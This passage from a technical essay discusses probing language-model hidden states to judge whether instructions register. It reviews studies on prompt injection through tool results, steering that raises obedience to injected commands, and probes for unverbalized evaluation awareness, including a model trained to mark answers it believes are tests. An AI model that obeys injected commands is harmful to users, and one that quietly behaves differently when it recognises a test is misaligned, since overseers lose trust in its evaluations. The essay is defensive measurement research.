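Mogford, who tests AI systems for security weaknesses, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b and found the same overall pattern. Mogford then compared text in the style of the model's reasoning with plainer versions of the same text. About 95% of the difference between the two versions' hidden states lay outside the directions the role probe measures. Among texts of the same style, the probe's score no longer predicted whether the model would comply. Both findings suggest that style may affect behaviour in a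 way the probe doesn't capture.

Mogford's interventions did not settle the question. Moving the hidden states along the probe's direction changed the score but hardly changed behaviour. Moving them along a direction built to control compliance had almost no effect either, so the method may have been too weak to change behaviour. Replacing the hidden states of the whole passage lowered compliance from 75% to 25% on 16 prompts, but a random change of the same size lowered it just as much.

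One of the paper's authors replied that the probes measure role confusion without necessarily finding the direction that causes it, and that the evidence for causation comes from the trials with a fixed command. The author argued that any other explanation would need a factor that responds to role tags, changes with the surrounding text and affects obedience, and that such a factor would in practice be part of the role. This assumes that a single factor does all three. The surrounding text could change two things, one that raises the probe's score and another that makes the model obey.

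A follow-up post, *Steering role confusion*, gives more direct evidence. It compares gpt-oss-20b's hidden states for the same command in two contexts, one suggesting that the user wrote it and one suggesting that it came from a tool result, and uses the average difference as a steering vector. Adding this vector to the command's hidden states at layer 11 raised how often the model obeyed from nearly 0 to nearly 80%, and steering the other way lowered a high rate to nearly 0. The text did not change, so the model must have used something that this vector represents.

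The vector most plausibly represents the apparent source of the command, although it may include anything else that differed between the two contexts. It came from the surrounding text, not from changing the real tags. The experiment is good evidence that the apparent role affects obedience, but it doesn't test whether the hidden states also contain the real role.

### Predicting which instruction will win

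When a system message and a user message conflict, hidden states can help predict which one the model will follow. Ye and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b with 160 of Geng's conflicting prompts. The ratio of system to user probability, measured before the model replied, predicted with an AUC of 0.74 whether the model would follow the user's instruction. The AUC was 0.59 for the number of tokens and 0.60 for the average length of the hidden-state vectors. The comparison did not include output probabilities.

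The score may partly reflect position. In a separate test, a correctly tagged system message that began 100 tokens into the text had a system probability of about 5%, while untagged text at the start had one close to 100%. Real system messages normally come first, so a model can usually identify them by position without using the tag.

Zeng ran a much larger test on Llama-3.1-8B, using 120,000 prompts. Each prompt contained two instructions that conflicted on language, length or the use of keywords. In some prompts, one instruction was in the system message and the other was in the user message. In others, both were in the user message but were attributed to sources with different standing, such as a chief executive and an intern. Zeng labelled each reply by which instruction it obeyed, if either, and trained linear probes to predict the label from the model's activations at the last token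 of the prompt. The probes' AUC exceeded 0.89 for every type of conflict.

This figure is a micro-average, which pools the scores for all three labels and can be high even for a classifier that ignores the prompt. If the three outcomes occur in 70, 20 and 10% of cases, a classifier that gives every prompt those probabilities has a micro-averaged AUC of 0.80. A probe could score even higher by learning how often the model obeys each kind of instruction, a shortcut also open to the probes of Heo and colleagues. An AUC of 0.89 therefore need not mean that the hidden state represents which role has priority. Separate AUCs for each label and each kind of instruction would be more informative.

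Zeng did not report an output-probability baseline for this prediction, but did calculate how much each instruction adds, directly through attention, to the logit of the model's most likely first token. The two instructions pushed this logit in opposite directions in 25.6% of conflicts between system and user, compared with 16.4% when the prompt attributed the instructions to a majority and a minority of experts. These contributions describe how the instructions affect one token's logit, but not how well the output distribution predicts which instruction wins.

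A classifier trained on the first-token logprobs would probably do well when the instructions name different languages, since the first word of a reply often shows which language it is in. It might do much worse when one instruction asks for ten sentences and the other asks for five, because both replies could begin the same way.

### Signs of injected text

Hidden states can also show whether a model has just read injected text, whatever it does next. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, studied eight open-weight models, with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office software. At each turn, they took a hidden state from just before the model began to write and used a linear probe to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injected command.

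Probes on the best layer of each model reached an AUC between 0.934 and 0.979 on tasks, attacks and system prompts absent from training. Dong and colleagues picked that layer by its score on the same test data, so these figures are slightly optimistic. The probes identify whether a model was exposed to injected text, not which role it assigned to that text. A model could represent a command both as suspicious and as user text.

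Dong and colleagues did take an output-probability measurement, though they used it to interpret the probes and not as a matched baseline. They started the model's reasoning with a question that had two possible answers, A and B, such as whether a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. They then read the probabilities of the two letters, asked again with the options swapped, and averaged:

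score = ½ [P(A, original order) + P(B, swapped order)]

where A in the original order and B in the swapped order both mean yes. The average largely cancels a preference for one letter. For seven of the models, the best question reached an AUC between 0.837 and 0.947 without any training. On Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.947 and the probe 0.976. On Qwen3.5-2B, the gap was much larger, at 0.753 against 0.979.

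Output probabilities can therefore reveal much of what the probes find, given a suitable question. Dong and colleagues picked the best of 96 relevant questions after seeing the results, which favours the outputs, but the probes had the advantage of training on tens of thousands of labelled turns. The two methods also used different samples of the data. Adding a question changes the prompt, so the result shows what the model can report when asked, and that information may have little influence on its ordinary replies.

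In the same study, a model sometimes appeared to recognise an attack but still failed to resist it. The researchers examined 634 turns in which the probe had correctly detected injected text, all from settings where Qwen3-8B was especially vulnerable. GPT-5.4 classified the model's reasoning and next action. In 47.0% of these turns, the model recognised the risk in its reasoning but did not defend against it. In 22.1%, it recognised the risk and acted safely, and in 30.9% its reasoning didn't mention the risk. Misreading the source of a text is therefore unlikely to explain every successful attack.

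In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested role probes alongside other detection methods on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They used 2,000 attacks on each model and divided them by whether the model had obeyed. The AUCs compare each group of attacks with the same 1,000 harmless prompts:

| Method | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
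|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe of Dong and colleagues | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Probe for the presence of an attack | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention to outside text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

The role probe gave higher scores to attacks that the model obeyed, as Ye and colleagues would predict, though the difference on Gemma is small. The 0.822 figure measures how well the probe separates successful attacks from harmless text, not from failed attacks. The probe that detects attacks gave higher scores to those the model rejected, perhaps because the most obvious attacks are easy both for the probe to detect and for the model to reject.

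Gupta and Tembey did not directly replicate Ye and colleagues' test. They measured the system probability of the outside text instead of its user probability, and they placed the text in a user message without tool tags. They also replaced some failed attacks with reworded versions that succeeded, and the new wording may have raised the role score. These replacements make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen, where the difference between the two groups was much larger. The rewording is unlikely to explain most of the effect on Qwen.

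Gupta and Tembey did not compare any of the methods with output probabilities. A classifier trained on first-token logprobs might detect many of the successful attacks, since a model that obeys an injected command will often begin its reply differently than it would begin a summary. The failed attacks would be a harder test, because a model that ignores the command may begin its reply exactly as it would for a harmless page. If a probe still detected the command in those cases and the logprob classifier did not, the probe would have found information in the hidden states that the classifier had not found in the first token's probabilities.

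## What would show that a model never registered something?

When a model ignores an injected command and summarises the page as usual, the command may leave no sign in the reply or in the first-token probabilities. Even then, it has almost always registered in the weakest sense, which is that it is distinguishable. It may not have registered in the other two senses, but an experiment can support that conclusion only for the kind of probe used or for the situations tested.

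### Different prompts almost always give different states

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard transformer almost surely gives any two different prompts different last-token hidden states. "Almost surely" means that exceptions exist, but a model that starts from random weights has probability zero of being one.

The proof takes two prompts, s and s′, and considers the squared distance between their last states,

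g(θ) = ‖h(s) − h(s′)‖²

as a function of the model's weights θ. The operations in a transformer are smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), which leaves only two possibilities. Either g is zero for every choice of weights, or it is zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Polynomials behave the same way: unless a polynomial is zero everywhere, it has finitely many roots, and a random real number will miss them all. To exclude the first possibility, it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the last tokens differ, weights that simply pass on the last token's input vector will do. If the difference comes earlier, the weights can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first token that differs.

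Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent almost surely does not move the weights onto the exceptional set, because a step can stretch or bend the space of weights but can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs of them at once.

Real models meet the theorem's assumptions only approximately. The theorem covers gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with more elaborate optimisers such as Adam. It also requires smooth activation functions. All 18 models the researchers surveyed have these, but several are mixture-of-experts models, which switch abruptly between subnetworks, and the theorem's list of components doesn't include such a switch. Someone could also create a collision on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same input vector.

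The researchers therefore looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the last states of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and code, about 5 billion pairs in all, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states in the final layer were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. For two smaller models, they then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every token of the vocabulary to each. They compared up to 343 billion pairs per model and again found no collisions. They also found none in versions of several models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits. The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of code that differed only by a few line breaks at the end.

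Another test used 10,000 prompts, each a random 50-token passage from Wikipedia followed by "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The obvious next word is always "dog", but the two closest final states were still 3.5 apart in Mistral 7B and 6.2 apart in Llama-3.1-8B. Someone who looked only at the most likely token would have found no trace of the passages.

The full distributions would still have differed. Exact logprobs normally determine the last hidden state up to a linear transformation, and that state almost surely identifies the prompt. An exact output distribution would therefore almost surely identify the whole prompt, including any instruction in it. So any instruction a model receives almost certainly makes some difference inside the model.

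Nikolaou and colleagues infer that missing information cannot be the reason a probe fails. That is correct, but it applies equally to things the model never worked out. The hidden state at the last position determines the prompt, so it also determines whether the number of letters in the prompt is prime. The researchers' method for recovering prompts shows how much computation it may take to read information from hidden states. It runs a copy of the model on one candidate token after another until the hidden state matches, then moves on to the next position. On GPT-2 Small it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, but it needed the hidden state at every position. The researchers leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

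### Where the difference can vanish

The theorem treats hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that some pairs of different prompts have arbitrarily close last states. The proof compares a sequence with a copy that repeats its last token once more. If the influence of position fades with distance, the two last states converge as the sequence gets longer.

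The reason is that attention takes averages. If an attention head weights all positions equally, with each "1" in the prompt contributing 1 and a start marker contributing 0, the average is 50/51, or 0.9804, after fifty 1s and 51/52, or 0.9808, after fifty-one. In this range, bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, can represent only multiples of about 0.0039, so both averages become 0.9805. Another part of the model might still preserve the difference. But when Barbero and colleagues measured the last states in Gemma 7B, an older Google model, the difference was close to the limit of machine precision at about 50 repeated digits. Varying the digits delayed the convergence, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

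The two theorems are compatible because states can differ in theory by less than a computer can store. The collision tests were unlikely to find such cases because they drew mostly on ordinary text and code, which rarely contain long runs of one token. Rounding may erase the effect of adding a fifty-first "1" to a run of fifty, but it is unlikely to erase the effect of a sentence such as "reply in French".

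More commonly, a model fails to register text because the text never reached it. Software may drop the oldest messages when a conversation exceeds the context limit, and a chat template may strip a trailing space. The model then receives the same tokens as it would if the removed text had never been written, so it cannot register that text. A researcher can establish this by inspecting the tokens the model received, without using probabilities or probes.

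An instruction also can't affect hidden states at earlier positions, so testing a probe at those positions is a useful check. If the probe seems to detect the instruction there, the two sets of prompts must differ in some other way, and the probe's success at later positions is suspect too.

### What a failed probe rules out

Whether a property is decodable depends on the reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. They first fix a set V of permitted readers, such as all linear probes, and then define the *usable information* that X contains about Y as

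I(V; X → Y) = H(V; Y) − H(V; Y | X)

Here X would be a hidden state and Y a property of the prompt. H(V; Y) is the average surprise of the best reader in V that is not given X, and the last term is the average surprise of the best reader in V that is given X. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the true value of Y. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

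Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an encrypted message. It contains as much information about the sender's plans as the original text for a reader with unlimited computing power, but almost none for a reader who understands language and can't break the code. Decrypting the message therefore creates usable information. The data processing inequality would rule this out, but it assumes readers with unlimited computing power. Similarly, a later layer of a model can make a property readable by a linear probe that failed on an earlier layer.

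A linear probe can fail completely even when the hidden state contains the information it is looking for. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when the prompt contains an instruction, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it does not, with all four equally common. No straight line separates the two cases, and a linear probe can do no better than assign 50% probability to each, so the information usable by it is 0 bits. A probe that can multiply the two numbers is always right, because the product is 1 with the instruction and −1 without it, so its usable information is 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding can combine high total information with low usable information.

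A probe's result also depends on the amount of training data. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error of an estimate from a finite sample. This limit typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it, and the limit is larger for more flexible probes. A linear probe may miss a nonlinear encoding, and a flexible probe may miss it too by overfitting a small training set.

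Using a more powerful reader doesn't solve the problem, because the last state almost surely identifies the prompt. A powerful enough reader could reconstruct the prompt and work out the property itself, so its success would reveal nothing about the model's computation. Researchers have to restrict the reader for a positive result to mean anything. A negative result then applies only to readers of that kind, at the layers and positions they examined, with the training data they had.

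### Routes through a grid and failed logins

The second task in the study by Villuri and colleagues is a good example of a careful negative result. An ant starts at the origin and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up", and the model has to judge whether a statement about the ant's final position is true. Each false statement gave the true endpoint of another route, so the statement alone contained no clue to the answer, and a probe given only the statement had an AUC of exactly 0.500. As in the logic experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time.

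| Route | AUC of the YES-NO margin | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short (2–3 steps) | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Long (4–6 steps) | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The results for short routes make the result for long ones more convincing. The model could partly do the task on short routes, and there the same kind of probe found the verdict, so the method could detect one. The researchers also had more examples of long routes (1,600 against 1,300), so a shortage of data is a less likely explanation for the long-route result.

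Even so, it is slightly too strong to conclude that the signal is absent for the long routes. If the 1,600 trials were independent and half the statements were true, chance would rarely move the AUC more than 0.03 from 0.5. An AUC of 0.58 therefore probably reflects a weak signal, and a different readout method might have found a stronger one.

The same problem with counting came up in a study that gave Qwen2.5-1.5B about 4,000 simulated login session records. Three failed logins permanently locked the account, and logging out reset the count. The records never stated whether the account was locked, so the model could only infer it from the events. Linear probes identified which of six states the account was in with 88.6% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for a classifier that used only the text.

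The probes had the most trouble telling two failures from a lockout. In sessions where the order of events determined which of the two had occurred, accuracy was 50.8%, and no layer did meaningfully better than guessing. In a second set of records, which began by stating the rules, accuracy was still only 56%.

The researchers then tested whether the model had encoded a wrong count or the probe was guessing. The probe's confidence couldn't settle this, because it was 79 to 93% even when the probe was wrong. So they trained two new probes on separate halves of the data. If the hidden states encoded a definite but wrong count, both probes should have given that count. In the cases the original probe got wrong, the two new probes agreed only 34% of the time, which is good evidence that the original probe was guessing.

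The researchers concluded that the model does not store the distinction, but a nonlinear reader might have found it, since records with two and with three failures are different prompts and their last states almost surely differ. The model also may not have needed to store the count at the position they examined, because each failed login has its own hidden states and the model could attend to all of them later, when someone tries to write to the account. The researchers planned to test this by encouraging the model to write while the account was locked, but did not run the test.

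### Instructions that wait for a condition

Some instructions should have no effect most of the time. Suppose a system message includes "If asked about dates, answer in French", and the user asks for the capital of Italy. A model that has taken in the instruction should give the same answer as it would without the instruction. An unchanged first token is therefore correct, and isn't evidence that the model missed the instruction.

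To test a dormant instruction, the researcher has to create its condition. As in the control-question correction, this requires four measurements, with and without the instruction, on a question about a date and on a question about something else. If m is the logit margin between French and English openings, the effect of interest is

conditional effect = [m(date, with) − m(date, without)] − [m(other, with) − m(other, without)]

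For example, the instruction might move the margin from −6 to +5 on the date question and from −6 to −5.5 on the question about Italy. The conditional effect is 11 − 0.5 = 10.5. The shift of 0.5 may come simply from the word "French" appearing in the prompt. A researcher who had asked only about Italy would have found only that small shift.

The condition can also arise in the middle of a reply. If a model is told to write all dates in French, a short biography may show no sign of the instruction until the first date. Researchers can supply the biography up to that point and read the output distribution there. Probes can look for the instruction earlier, but researchers can't tell whether the model would use it until the condition arises.

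A long system message may contain dozens of rules that apply only under certain conditions. Testing the model with a few ordinary questions can't show that it disregarded the message, because most of the rules would not have applied.

### How small an effect could the test have missed?

Even when the condition is right, the measurements vary between runs. A processor handles several prompts at once, and the other prompts in the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order gives slightly different sums. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times on four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and recorded the ten most likely tokens at each position. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5 points.

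Most of the stable probabilities were stable only because they were close to zero, where the same change in a logit moves a probability much less. Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities. The noise is therefore easier to judge on the logit scale, where the same limit works for likely and unlikely tokens. The noise also grew with the number of prompts in a batch. Each run used a single processor. Commercial services spread work over many processors and may vary more.

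On a commercial service, the model may also change during an experiment. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for over four months. At one provider, Fireworks, they detected about 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year. If a researcher takes all the readings without an instruction one week and all the readings with it the next, such a change could look like an effect of the instruction or hide a real one. Alternating between prompts with and without the instruction largely avoids this.

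Chauvin and colleagues' test also illustrates why a method for detecting differences may be unsuitable for showing that there are none. When a token is missing from a top-k list, they give it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value can't be higher. A token that fell from −8 to −15 may then seem to have fallen only to −9. This helps avoid false alarms, but it biases the result in favour of anyone trying to show that nothing changed.

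The most common mistake is to treat a non-significant difference as proof of no difference. Suppose ten pairs of prompts, each with one version that includes an instruction and one that omits it, give an average margin shift of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.4. The shift is not significant, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a substantial effect remains possible. With 400 pairs and the same average, the standard error would fall to about 0.06 and the interval would run from about 0.0 to 0.2.

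In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses the smallest shift that would matter before collecting data, say 0.5 logits in either direction. If the whole 90% interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the researcher can reject any larger shift at the 5% level. The 400 pairs pass this test, but the ten pairs don't. The researcher needs to justify the limit, because a shift of 0.5 can reverse an answer when the margin starts at −0.3 but makes no practical difference to the written answer when it starts at −12.

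The same reasoning applies to probes. If a probe's measured AUC is exactly 0.50, ruling out a true AUC above 0.55 at the 5% level requires about 180 independent test examples of each kind. With 30 of each, the same score would be compatible with a true AUC above 0.6.

When only text is available, the researcher has to count replies. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction r of replies, the chance of not seeing it in n independent samples is (1 − r)ⁿ. Finding no French replies in 300 samples excludes rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't exclude a rate of 0.3%, at which 41% of such experiments would also find none. Excluding 0.3% takes about 1,000 samples, and one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the behaviour depends on a single token and the interface returns its logprob, one request can reveal a probability of one in 10,000.

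These limits assume random sampling. Under greedy decoding, 300 repetitions provide little more information than one. Randomly drawing 300 samples from one prompt sets a limit only for that prompt. Drawing one sample from each of 300 prompts sets a limit on the average rate across prompts of that kind, but an individual prompt could still trigger the behaviour every time.

### Testing the method on a known case

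A large sample doesn't help if the method can't detect what it's looking for. Scientists guard against this with a *positive control*, a case where they know the answer is yes. To test whether a model registered an instruction to reply in French that it didn't follow, a researcher could first apply the same probe to similar prompts where the model did reply in French. If the probe doesn't detect the instruction in those cases either, its failure to detect it in the original case isn't evidence that the model never registered it.

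For some properties, nobody knows which cases are positive. One is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Developers often measure this by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute that show the weakness of this method. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation spontaneously in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. Less frequent remarks therefore didn't mean less ability to recognise a test. The later answers don't settle whether Opus 4.6 had recognised the test at the time, because the question itself may have prompted the thought.

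A probe can also detect a difference that doesn't show in the model's text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, a linear probe at the best layer separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUC above 0.7. Yet a judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of replies to benchmark questions, and the probe's scores barely correlated with the judge's (below 0.19 in absolute value). However, benchmark questions differ from users' messages in topic and style, so a probe could separate them even if the model had never recognised a test. Steering four of the models along the probe's direction did make them talk more about evaluation, so the direction has some connection to the concept.

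Donnelly and colleagues solved the labelling problem by training a model to mark the prompts it takes for tests. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed mentions of evaluation and of the symbol from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers.

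On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model added the symbol to 5.0% of answers. The rate rose to 94.3% when the system message stated that this was an evaluation, and fell to zero when it stated that it was not. The label is incomplete, though, because on tasks that involve tools the symbol stayed rare even when the system message announced an evaluation. Without such a message, the model reacted mainly to the format of exam questions and hardly at all to suspicious requests.

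The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from hidden states before it appeared, using three kinds of reader. One was a set of linear probes. The second was the Jacobian Lens, which turns a hidden state into token scores by replacing the remaining layers with their average linear effect. The third was the Activation Oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about a hidden state. They built all three on the original model, so none had learned what the symbol meant. These are the AUCs for the best version of each, just before the model began to reason:

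| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' messages) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench (tests of evaluation awareness) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers (tests of evaluation awareness) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The high scores on BBH are hard to interpret because the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.97. On Triggers, all three methods performed close to chance. If they find no evaluation awareness on such prompts, that is very weak evidence that a model lacks it, since they also fail to detect it in a model that demonstrably has it.

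The hidden states may still have contained the information despite this failure. When the researchers sampled several answers to one prompt, the symbol was usually either consistently present or consistently absent, so the prompt largely determined the outcome. The hidden states at the end of the prompt almost surely identify that prompt. A probe trained directly on the symbol might have done much better, but no such labels exist for an ordinary model, so the experiment tests the readers that researchers could actually use.

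A positive control also has to resemble the case of interest. An instruction in capital letters is easy to detect, so success with it would be little evidence of success with a polite request in the middle of a long document. As Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge, this model probably makes detection easier than usual because it relies on conspicuous cues and still signals recognition through the symbol.

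### A protocol for negative claims

These steps apply to an instruction given to a model whose hidden states are accessible. With less access, some steps are impossible and the conclusion is weaker.

1. State the claim in one sense only (distinguishable, decodable or used), and choose the smallest effect that would matter.
2. Inspect the exact tokens that reach the model, after the software has applied the chat template and cut any text.
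3. Write matched prompts with the instruction, with a mere mention of the same words, and with neither. Include questions that meet the instruction's condition.
4. Repeat identical prompts to measure the noise, and alternate the versions.
5. Test the method on a similar instruction that the model is known to follow. Also test it where the answer must be no, either at positions before the instruction or in runs where no later position can attend to it.
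6. Measure the outputs where the instruction should matter, including later positions in the reply. Use many tokens' logprobs if possible, and apply an equivalence test.
7. Train probes at several layers and positions, test them on new wordings, and try at least one nonlinear reader.
8. Copy hidden states from prompts with the instruction into prompts without it, several layers at a time, and check whether the behaviour follows.

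| Outcome | Strongest justified sentence |
|---|---|
| The instruction's tokens are missing from the input | The model never received the instruction. |
| All later hidden states are identical, bit for bit | At this precision, the instruction changed nothing that the model computed from this prompt. |
| None of 300 random replies shows the behaviour | With this prompt, the behaviour occurs in fewer than about 1% of replies (95% confidence). |
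| The interval for the margin shift lies within ±0.5 | In the situations tested, the instruction moves this margin by less than 0.5 logits on average. |
| Probes score at chance but detect the known case | Probes of this kind, with this much data, did not find the instruction at these layers and positions. |
| Probes score at chance and miss the known case | The test supports no conclusion about the instruction. |
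| Probes succeed but the outputs pass the equivalence test | The instruction is decodable, and its average effect on the outputs tested is smaller than the chosen limit. |
| Copied hidden states have no effect on the behaviour | Copying these states was not enough to make the model follow the instruction. |
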